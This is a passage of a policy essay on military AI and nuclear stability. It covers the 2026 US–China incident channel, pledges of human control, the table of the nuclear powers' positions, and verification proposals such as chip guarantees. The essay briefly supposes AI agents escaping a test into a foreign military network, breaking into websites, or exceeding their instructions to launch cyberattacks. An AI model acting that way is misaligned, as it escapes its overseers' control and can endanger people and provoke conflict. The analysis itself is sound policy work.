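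The incident channel is the most practical result, but much of it was still undecided. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different incidents in mind:

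- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

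Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

Such a channel would work best for an accident that one side recognises and the other might mistake for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese military network, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing concluded that it was an attack. President Barack Obama set a precedent in October 2016 when he used the hotline with Moscow to warn Vladimir Putin about cyber interference in the American election, although he was complaining about Russian actions, not disclosing an American accident.

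The channel would help much less with errors in a government's own analysis. The false, AI-generated intelligence report that alarmed American officials in spring 2026 was dangerous because people believed it. A government that believes a false report does not know it has an incident to declare. It could use the channel to ask its rival whether the report was true, but it might not trust the answer.

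### What came of the November talks

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was to advance the dialogue. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also expected them to have a direct channel for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

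Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change, since Trump had long argued that regulation would help China. It also reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

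Bessent was more specific in a television interview, where he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's account presents a shared aim for AI in general, whereas Bessent described a completed agreement about military operations.

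Even Bessent's version leaves much undefined. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, but it is unclear whether putting launchers on alert or breaking into a command network would count as one. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it covers both a planner who wrote the target list months earlier and an operator who had 20 seconds to object. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

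The two presidents discussed AI before the November deadline for an exchange, and Bessent had presented their meeting as part of the dialogue. But public accounts describe a conversation between leaders rather than a session in which specialists compared tests or agreed on a threshold for reporting incidents. Whether the deadline was met therefore depends on what counts as an exchange. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

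The three-way summit with Putin produced even less on AI, since the leaders' declaration does not mention it. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which could take up AI later. However, Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

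### Where the nine nuclear powers stand

| Country | Public position on people and nuclear decisions | Vote on resolution 80/23 | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Promised human control in 2022 and 2024; says it agreed in 2026 to keep humans involved in major military operations | Against | Text ignored AI's benefits |
| United Kingdom | Promised human control in 2022 | Against | Text ignored AI's benefits |
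| France | Promised human control in 2022 | Against | Text ignored AI's benefits |
| China | Promised human control of the decision in 2024; called in 2026 for human control of AI generally | Abstained | Similar to the Western reason |
| Russia | Its missile commander called replacing humans "currently impractical" | Against | Nuclear powers should discuss it first |
| India | Doctrine reserves the decision to civilian leaders | Abstained | None reported |
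| Pakistan | A National Command Authority decides | Abstained | Text too narrow and blind to national differences |
| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | Against | None reported |
| North Korea | A 2022 law provides for an "automatic" strike if an attack endangers its command system | Against | None reported |

The preamble to resolution 80/23 takes note of promises by only China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Karakaev's remark is a weaker assurance than any of these, because "currently" allows Russia to change its position when the technology improves. India and Pakistan have said who decides, but not how much of the work leading to the decision a machine may do. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on controlling them.

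North Korea's law is the most alarming text on the list, but "automatic" may not mean that a machine would fire. The law refers to an operational plan decided in advance, which could be standing orders to officers. In that case, North Korea could promise human control without changing the law.

The promises therefore come mainly from the states with the least need to automate. Michael Horowitz considers North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, the most likely to automate in risky ways, and neither is on the Assembly's list. China is a partial exception, since it made its promise while its forces were much smaller than America's or Russia's. Promises may still have an effect, but the existing ones are weak evidence of what a frightened government would do.

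Countries without nuclear weapons keep asking nuclear-armed states for further commitments on AI. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their arsenals. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

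### Human control from sensor to launch order

An automated system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Su and colleagues find that governments attach different meanings to human control, and that some may equate it with either arrangement. They also find that states have not defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

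The gap matters because a leader's decision is only one step in a long chain.

| Step | What software could do | Covered by "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024)? | Covered by "informing and executing" (2022)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors pick up heat or a radar echo | Discard signals that look like noise | No | If "critical" |
| Analysts judge whether it is an attack | Classify the object and give a confidence level | No | If "critical" |
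| Officers brief the leader | Choose which facts to show first | No | If "critical" |
| Staff prepare responses | Rank the options and leave some out | No | If "critical" |
| The leader decides | Recommend an option | Yes | Yes |
| The order reaches the crews | Route and check the message | Probably not | If "critical" |
| The crews fire | Assign or adjust targets | Probably not | If "critical" |

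A government could automate every row of the table except the fifth and still keep the 2024 promise. For example, satellite software could report an attack with 98% confidence, a second program could summarise the evidence on one page, and a third could offer four ways to retaliate but not the option of waiting. If the president read the page and picked an option, a person would still have made the decision, even though machines had chosen nearly everything the president knew about it. Kimball similarly worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of options that leave out more creative solutions.

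AI could make a mistaken launch much more likely even if a human makes every launch decision. As a rough illustration, suppose a warning system sends a leader five false alarms in fifty years. If sceptical officers present each alarm along with their doubts, the chance of a mistaken launch might be 1% per alarm, or about 5% over the whole period. If software instead reports each alarm with high confidence and leaves out the oddities that might have troubled an officer like Petrov, the chance might rise to 10% per alarm, or about 41% over the fifty years.

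Software could also reduce the danger by catching false alarms before they reach the leader. In this example, it would have to catch about nine out of ten just to offset the leader's greater trust in those that get through. That may be achievable. The benefits of AI that Western governments refer to probably include this filtering and the extra time that faster analysis could give a leader.

But a filter strict enough to remove most false alarms might also remove a real warning. If software filtered out the signs of an actual attack, leaders would never get the chance to decide how to respond, so a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons would not apply. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to adopt AI more quickly.

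The people in the chain also have difficulty inspecting it. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyberspace, who argues that the opacity of AI in systems such as nuclear control complicates decisions and creates doubts about the system's conclusions in an emergency. Human control can then fail if the leader accepts an answer that nobody can explain, or rejects a correct one because nobody can explain it.

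Another gap is that a promise of human control does not specify which human must have it. A leader who authorises a submarine captain or a regional commander to fire under certain conditions has still left the decision with a person. In most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system, people would have carried out the launch after a machine treated the General Staff's silence as permission. A government that built something similar with modern AI could argue that it had kept the 2024 promise, because the officers in the bunker would still choose whether to fire. Others could reply that the machine had made the decision and the officers merely carried it out, and the published wording does not settle which view is right.

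The broader wording of 2022 closes some of these gaps, but only if "critical" is read strictly. Early warning must be critical to informing a nuclear decision if anything is, yet militaries have used automated warning systems for decades. The three governments presumably do not think they are breaking their promise, so they must believe it is enough for a person to supervise or check the software. A useful agreement would have to specify how much checking is enough and how much time the person needs for it.

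Still, the narrow promise has some value. It rules out the most frightening design, a machine that fires without any human involvement, and gives officials who oppose such a machine something to cite. It also required little enough of China and the United States that they could accept it despite their rivalry. That is a weakness too, since there is no public evidence that either government had to cancel anything to make the promise.

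### Why the pledges leave arms races alone

A pledge of human control covers how a state handles its own nuclear weapons. It does not address the fear behind a complementary race, which is that a rival with better AI might threaten those weapons. The United States could leave every nuclear decision to its president and still use AI to search for Chinese launchers and submarines, so China would have the same reasons as before to add missiles.

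Su and colleagues think AI could disturb deterrence through its use in nuclear command systems, in tracking nuclear forces, and in conventional weapons that can reach those forces. The pledges cover only the first. Pakistan objected to resolution 80/23 partly because of this omission. Whatever its other reasons for its vote, Pakistan was right that a resolution on command systems leaves out much of the danger, especially for a country that had lost radars and had its air bases hit seven months earlier.

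The 2026 talks do not fill the gap. War on the Rocks points out that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel would restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and that both lack any means of enforcement or verification. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

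Strict human control could even add slightly to the pressure for more missiles. In the earlier example, a state had 100 mobile launchers, and an enemy could destroy 95% of them. If the state managed to launch on warning in half of all attacks, it could expect to fire 52.5 missiles. If careful human checks slowed its response so that launching on warning worked in only 30% of attacks, it could expect to fire only 33.5 and would need about 57 more launchers to make up the difference.

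A government may well think this a good trade, since 57 extra launchers are less dangerous than a mistaken launch. A state whose missiles are hard to find would not face the choice, because it could wait. But the states under the most pressure to automate are the ones that cannot wait, and a promise of human control does not make their missiles safer from attack.

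## Proposals for limits on AI and the problem of checking them

A promise of human control is easy to make partly because nobody else can check it. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but inspectors have no similar way to measure what software can do. Any proposal to limit AI between nuclear powers has to address this problem, and some do so much better than others.

### Why software is harder to limit than missiles

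Limits on AI are harder to check than limits on missile silos, which take years to build, stay in place and show up in satellite images. An engineer needs only minutes to copy a program that finds missile launchers, can keep it on an ordinary hard drive and can rewrite it overnight.

If inspectors made 18 surprise visits a year, as New START allowed, and always chose the right building and recognised any violation, they would have a 96% chance of catching a state that broke the rules for 60 days, perhaps by loading extra warheads. They would have a 5% chance of catching a state that installed forbidden software for a single day during a crisis.

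Inspection is also riskier for the inspected state when it involves software. A rival that reads the code of a launcher-finding program may learn what the program looks for and hide its launchers accordingly, whereas knowing how many warheads a missile carries doesn't help a rival stop it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that great powers don't yet know what military advantages AI will bring, which makes them reluctant to give any up.

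Even complete access to an AI system might not let inspectors confirm that it complies with agreed limits. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from both sides can repeat, such as neutron counts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no comparable measurement for AI, because methods for working out how a neural network reaches its answers are still too immature to convince all experts. It also notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and may change the technology while diplomats are still negotiating. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, similarly warn that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules.

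Negotiators would also have to agree on what the rules cover. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command (NC3) systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military networks feed or could feed into NC3. A rule about AI "in NC3" might therefore miss the software that most influences a warning.

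Even defining basic terms takes time. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), its American and Chinese experts realised early on that they lacked shared definitions and decided to write parallel glossaries. Brookings first published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* in 2024, five years after the dialogue began, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

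### What an outsider can see

| What a rival can observe | How | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, export records, a shared registry | What their owner runs on them |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power supply | Whether they serve customers or train a military model |
| Weapons tests | Radar, satellites, intercepted signals | Whether a person or software was in control |
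| Deployed weapons | Satellite images, parades, wreckage | Which software they carry |
| Conduct | Encounters at sea, in the air and on networks | Whether it was deliberate |

Rules on the items in the first column are easier to check than rules on those in the last, but a rule must meet other conditions to be worth having. Both sides have to read its terms the same way and expect to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. It should also make a first strike or a weapons build-up less likely. A limit on the number of data centres, for example, would be fairly easy to check but would do little for a country whose rival already has good software for finding missile launchers.

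### Red lines for cyberattacks

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in the unofficial dialogue. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang would ban AI from autonomously deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

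These red lines are narrow. Sisson's rule is aimed at attacks that nobody ordered, such as those by a program that malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control. A president could follow the rule and still order an AI to break into China's command network. Preventing unordered attacks would help crisis stability, but China would still have to worry about deliberate ones and would have the same reasons to add missiles.

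The rule would also be very hard to check. A government that discovers an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose to enter. A state that had broken the rule could say that an officer approved the operation or that the software malfunctioned. A complete ban on entering nuclear command networks would avoid this question, because any intrusion would break it. But it would also ban spying that governments value, and the victim would still have to identify the intruder.

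The incentive to accept the red line may weaken over time. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the US Army is building AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the effort, said a human was still in the loop in all of this work, but that the agents would gain autonomy as they proved reliable. A rule against attacks that no human ordered would therefore restrict the army little now but more later, which is a good reason to agree on it soon.

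Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use such a line in time. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. The hotline might work better if duty officers could send a standard notice without asking permission, much as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres exchange routine notices.

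### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that a malfunctioning drone would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack. He thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime, but that it faces a basic difficulty because nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is.

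The agreement could partly avoid this difficulty by regulating behaviour. If an uncrewed boat drives straight at a destroyer, the destroyer's crew can record its speed and course whether or not anyone was steering it remotely. A rule that such boats must keep a certain distance would not need to define autonomy.

Proving that an incident was an accident is harder. A state that wanted to provoke its rival would also call the incident an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Withdrawing every boat of the same type for a week would be more convincing, because the rival could see the withdrawal and the owner would lose the use of the boats.

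Horowitz also worries that sharing information could reveal a state's capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective. This may limit the agreement to fairly harmless information, such as where a navy is testing uncrewed vessels and whom to call if one malfunctions. Even that would be useful in a crowded sea, though it would not affect states' reasons for building more nuclear weapons.

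### Measures for India and Pakistan

Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, argues that India and Pakistan can reduce the risks from AI without a broad arms control agreement. She proposes that they:

- publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches;
- set up a dedicated channel for incidents in which drones cross the border;
- adopt "pause-and-verify" rules, under which automated air defences need a second confirmation before they engage more targets during an unclear alert;
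- agree informally not to use cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command systems.

The first should be the easiest to agree on, since neither government has shown support for letting machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They disagree more about conventional weapons. Pakistan wants binding limits on autonomous weapons, while India prefers flexible norms that leave its options open.

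The drone channel would help when a drone strays or a radar crew misidentifies one, but not when a government sends drones and then denies it, as Pakistan did in May 2025. Khan also points out that militant groups can launch drones. A government might then be able to use the channel to say it was not responsible, but the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

Pausing to verify a target is more practical against slow weapons than fast ones. If radar first detects a low-flying object 31 kilometres away, a BrahMos missile would arrive in about 39 seconds, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour in about ten minutes. A 30-second check would use up most of the warning time for the missile but only 5% for the drone. No outsider could tell whether an air-defence crew had paused, but this matters less than usual because pausing also makes a country less likely to shoot down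 its own aircraft.

The cyber understanding is the hardest to word. A power station near a command centre may supply both the centre and a city, and an army that cut the power could claim it was targeting only the city. India and Pakistan could exchange lists of protected sites, as they do for nuclear facilities, but listing a command site might tell the other side where to attack.

### Safeguards for warning and launch

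The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. According to the association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, a human "in the loop" in nuclear operations has historically checked and analysed the system's information, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision. This role involves much more than approving a recommendation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), she says that people often lack the time, information or ability to challenge the system's recommendations.

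The most specific list of proposals is in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He wants automated "firebreaks" that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a human approves it. AI that assists with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Planners would not use AI to choose nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. States would also report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear command to a standing group of experts.

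A rule about physical connections is clear because engineers can trace a cable, whereas the meaning of "meaningful control" is open to dispute. But the rule does not stop a person from passing a mistaken warning between unconnected systems. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most serious risk may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, even if it has no authority over nuclear weapons. Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and is not an opponent of military AI.

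Safeguards for the warning systems themselves would address more of this danger. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a single program interprets the data from both, one flaw in it could produce two false alarms at once, perhaps as often as once every three years. A useful rule would therefore require separate software for the two kinds of sensor, with different developers and different training data.

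Similar rules could require decision-support software always to show evidence against an attack as well as evidence for one, and always to include waiting among the options. Trainers could insert errors into exercises to see whether officers notice them. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the same hearing as Mysyshyn, recommended asking whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He also warned that a small change in a statistical system's input can produce a very different output.

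Some of these limits would have drawbacks. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes to respond to an attack might choose more carefully with AI, because software could estimate the civilian deaths from each option. Kimball's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets could rule out some of this help. A narrower rule might let software estimate the consequences of options that people had written, but not write or remove options itself. That would keep much of the benefit, although software that badly underestimated the deaths from one option could still steer the president towards it.

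Outsiders could verify almost none of these limits. In the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, the political scientist Sheena Greitens asks whether promises of human control are credible when any use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify. The Arms Control Association calls for independent audits, but no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners examine its launch systems. Audits by a country's own inspectors could still find faults, and may be the most that is realistic for now.

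Governments have at least become more willing to describe their policies. In reports for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kimball, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Russia called the decisive role of human judgement "an immutable constant", which is much firmer than its missile commander's remark that replacing humans was "currently impractical". Neither report gives a rival anything to inspect, but a state could next publish its rules for separating warning software from launch systems.

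### Guarantees on chips

The most ambitious answer to the verification problem would build the checks into AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would put a small guarantee processor alongside each powerful AI chip, inside a secure enclosure. The processor would produce statements that outsiders could verify about what the chip has done or will be able to do. For example, it might confirm that the chip had not taken part in a training run above an agreed size. Depending on the agreement, it could also prevent the chip from breaking the rules. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

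This would reduce the need to choose between secrecy and inspection, because a rival could check the processor's report without reading the code. Both sides would have to trust the processor, and most of what that requires does not yet exist.

The first thing missing is a design that rival governments would trust. Companies already sell security modules and tamper-resistant cases, but they designed them to stop commercial theft, not a foreign intelligence agency. A government might also suspect that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency did this to two encryption standards. Governments could design the device together from scratch and require everyone to justify each choice. They could also use two processors, one from each side, and have the device lock if their answers differ. The two sides would still need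 a mechanism to compare the answers, and an enclosure around it that both trusted. They might solve this by putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

The chip factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, resident observers from each bloc, and independent tests of the chips. Inspectors would also pick perhaps one finished device in 1,000 at random and examine it in detail. If they always recognise a compromised chip, their chances of finding one are as follows.

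| Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling is good at catching a state that tries to train a large model in secret, because training takes many chips, but poor at catching one that tries to copy a powerful model out of the system, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device. They therefore propose several other layers of defence, including a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and help from national intelligence agencies in looking for cheats.

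States would also have to decide which chips to cover. Aarne and Petrie think any technical threshold would be imperfect but workable, provided that states monitor it and renegotiate it when necessary. The many powerful chips without guarantee processors would also have to be registered, because otherwise a state could stockpile them and train a model outside the system.

For nuclear stability, the main weakness is that the guarantees would cover large models much better than small ones. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, and a program that recognises launchers or filters sonar data may not need much. Hardware guarantees could therefore ease a race towards superintelligence, in which each side fears that the other will suddenly pull far ahead, but do little about software used to find missiles. Easing that race would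 still be valuable, because fear of a sudden lead might tempt a government to attack early. But the guarantees are a long way off, and the leading state would have to accept limits before it could be sure that the system worked.

### Leaving AI alone and protecting the weapons

A state can also reduce the danger without limits on AI by making its nuclear forces less vulnerable to the technology. It could hide its launchers better, buy quieter submarines, or build several separate links between its leaders and missile crews. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, the state does not need to launch on warning.

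Kimball wants nuclear powers to agree to move away from prompt retaliation. A rival would struggle to verify such a change, because a government could restore its old launch plans by issuing new orders. Storing warheads apart from missiles would be easier to verify if inspectors could visit, but a state whose missiles sit in vulnerable silos would be reluctant to accept it. A state can more safely slow its response after making its forces more survivable, because slowing it first may make the state easier to disarm.

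This order also fits Horowitz's view of who will sign a pledge of human control. He expects states that feel less secure in their second strike to be less willing to sign, because they may think automatic retaliation is worth the risk. Helping these states feel safer could therefore do more for human control than defining it better. But few governments would want to help a rival protect nuclear weapons aimed at them.

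Kimball also proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. By his count, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including silos that are still empty, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Countries could use satellites to check much of the freeze, and launchers are far easier to define than AI.

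A freeze would stop states from digging more silos, one of the most visible responses to a rival's AI. But a state with 500 single-warhead missiles could put three warheads on each and have 1,500 without adding a launcher. A freeze could even encourage this by ruling out new silos. Because extra warheads can also weaken crisis stability, a freeze would work better with a limit on warheads. That would again require inspectors, though they would count warheads rather than read software.

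### The case against limits

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, argues against such limits. Dodge and Hochberg claim that China wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and institutions will make the United States comply. They say China also wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and slowing everyone else down would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and with Soviet violations during the Cold War.

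They also think AI is poorly suited to arms control. One model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help biologists with proteins, and an inspector would see no difference between these uses. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument. Instead of arms control, they propose that the United States keep its lead by denying rivals chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and talent.

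Their point about inspection is largely correct and is a serious objection to treaties that would cap what AI can do. Their claim about China's motives is more doubtful. China did not endorse the 2024 and 2026 summit documents on military AI, and it abstained on the UN resolution about AI in nuclear command. A government that hoped to bind its rivals to rules it planned to break would more likely have supported them. However, China has made AI a formal part of its foreign ministry's arms control department, according to The Straits Times, and Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls for red lines that both countries recognise. China, like most states, may want some limits and not others.

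Denying China chips, the alternative to an agreement, also poses a verification problem, because the United States has to know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly this works now. Singapore has charged three men over servers whose destination they allegedly misrepresented, and at least 11 Chinese entities have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help to enforce export controls and to check an agreement, and governments that can't track chips well enough for a treaty will also struggle to enforce an embargo.

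Denying China chips might also make a nuclear build-up more likely. If China could not match American AI, it would have more reason to respond with missiles, which it can build at home. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs will last five to ten years. New missile silos could last much longer. Export controls may have other benefits that justify them, but their supporters should take this risk into account.

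Some supporters of arms control, as well as its opponents, fear losing an advantage. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, supports human control but doubts that Western rules alone are strategically defensible, and calls for commitments that other countries can verify.

The weight a state should give this fear depends on what it would lose if its rival cheated. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a government if both sides keep it, and nothing if it catches the rival cheating in time. The government thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will cheat. If the agreement caps the power of AI models, the government might lose 40 from undetected cheating, so it should sign only if it expects to catch at least 75% of cheating. If the agreement sets up an incident channel, the government might lose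 only 2 from a rival's lies. The channel would then be worth 4 on average even if the government never caught a lie.

War on the Rocks also argues that voluntary measures can be useful even when a state abandons them, because a break from an expected routine gives rivals an early warning that something has changed. For example, a state might suddenly stop sending notices of drone exercises after doing so for years. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

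If cheating were certain, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, neither agreement in the example would be worth signing. That would leave measures that a state would want to take whatever its rival did.

### Measures worth taking alone

| Measure | Could a rival check it? | Worth doing alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting only humans start cyberattacks on NC3 | Rarely | Yes, to avoid an attack nobody ordered |
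| Sharing information about autonomous systems | Partly | Sometimes, if it prevents a misunderstanding |
| Pausing automated air defences to verify a target | No | Yes against drones, less so against fast missiles |
| Separating warning software from launch systems | No | Yes |
| Putting guarantee processors on chips | In principle, once someone builds them | Probably not |
| Freezing the number of launchers | Mostly | Only if the existing force is large enough |
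| Protecting launchers and command links | Partly | Yes |

Most of the measures that are hardest to check are ones a sensible government would want anyway. A state that connected unreliable warning software to its missiles would endanger itself as much as its rival. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* similarly argues that governments have good reasons not to trust AI with launch decisions, given the risk of manipulated data and the lack of real nuclear wars to learn from.

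Self-interest is less likely to lead states to adopt safeguards that take time, because a state that feels vulnerable may prefer speed to safety. Such a state would not find a rival's advice to slow down very persuasive.

A state might have more success by offering its rival something useful. Horowitz suggests that the easiest measures to agree on may be the modern equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. A state can share the idea of such a lock without making its rival's weapons more destructive. For AI, it might share ways of testing whether warning crews notice a program's mistakes. Horowitz admits that it is unclear how this would work technically. Some methods that make warning software safer would also improve software for finding launchers, so sharing training methods for crews seems a safer place to start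 than sharing code.
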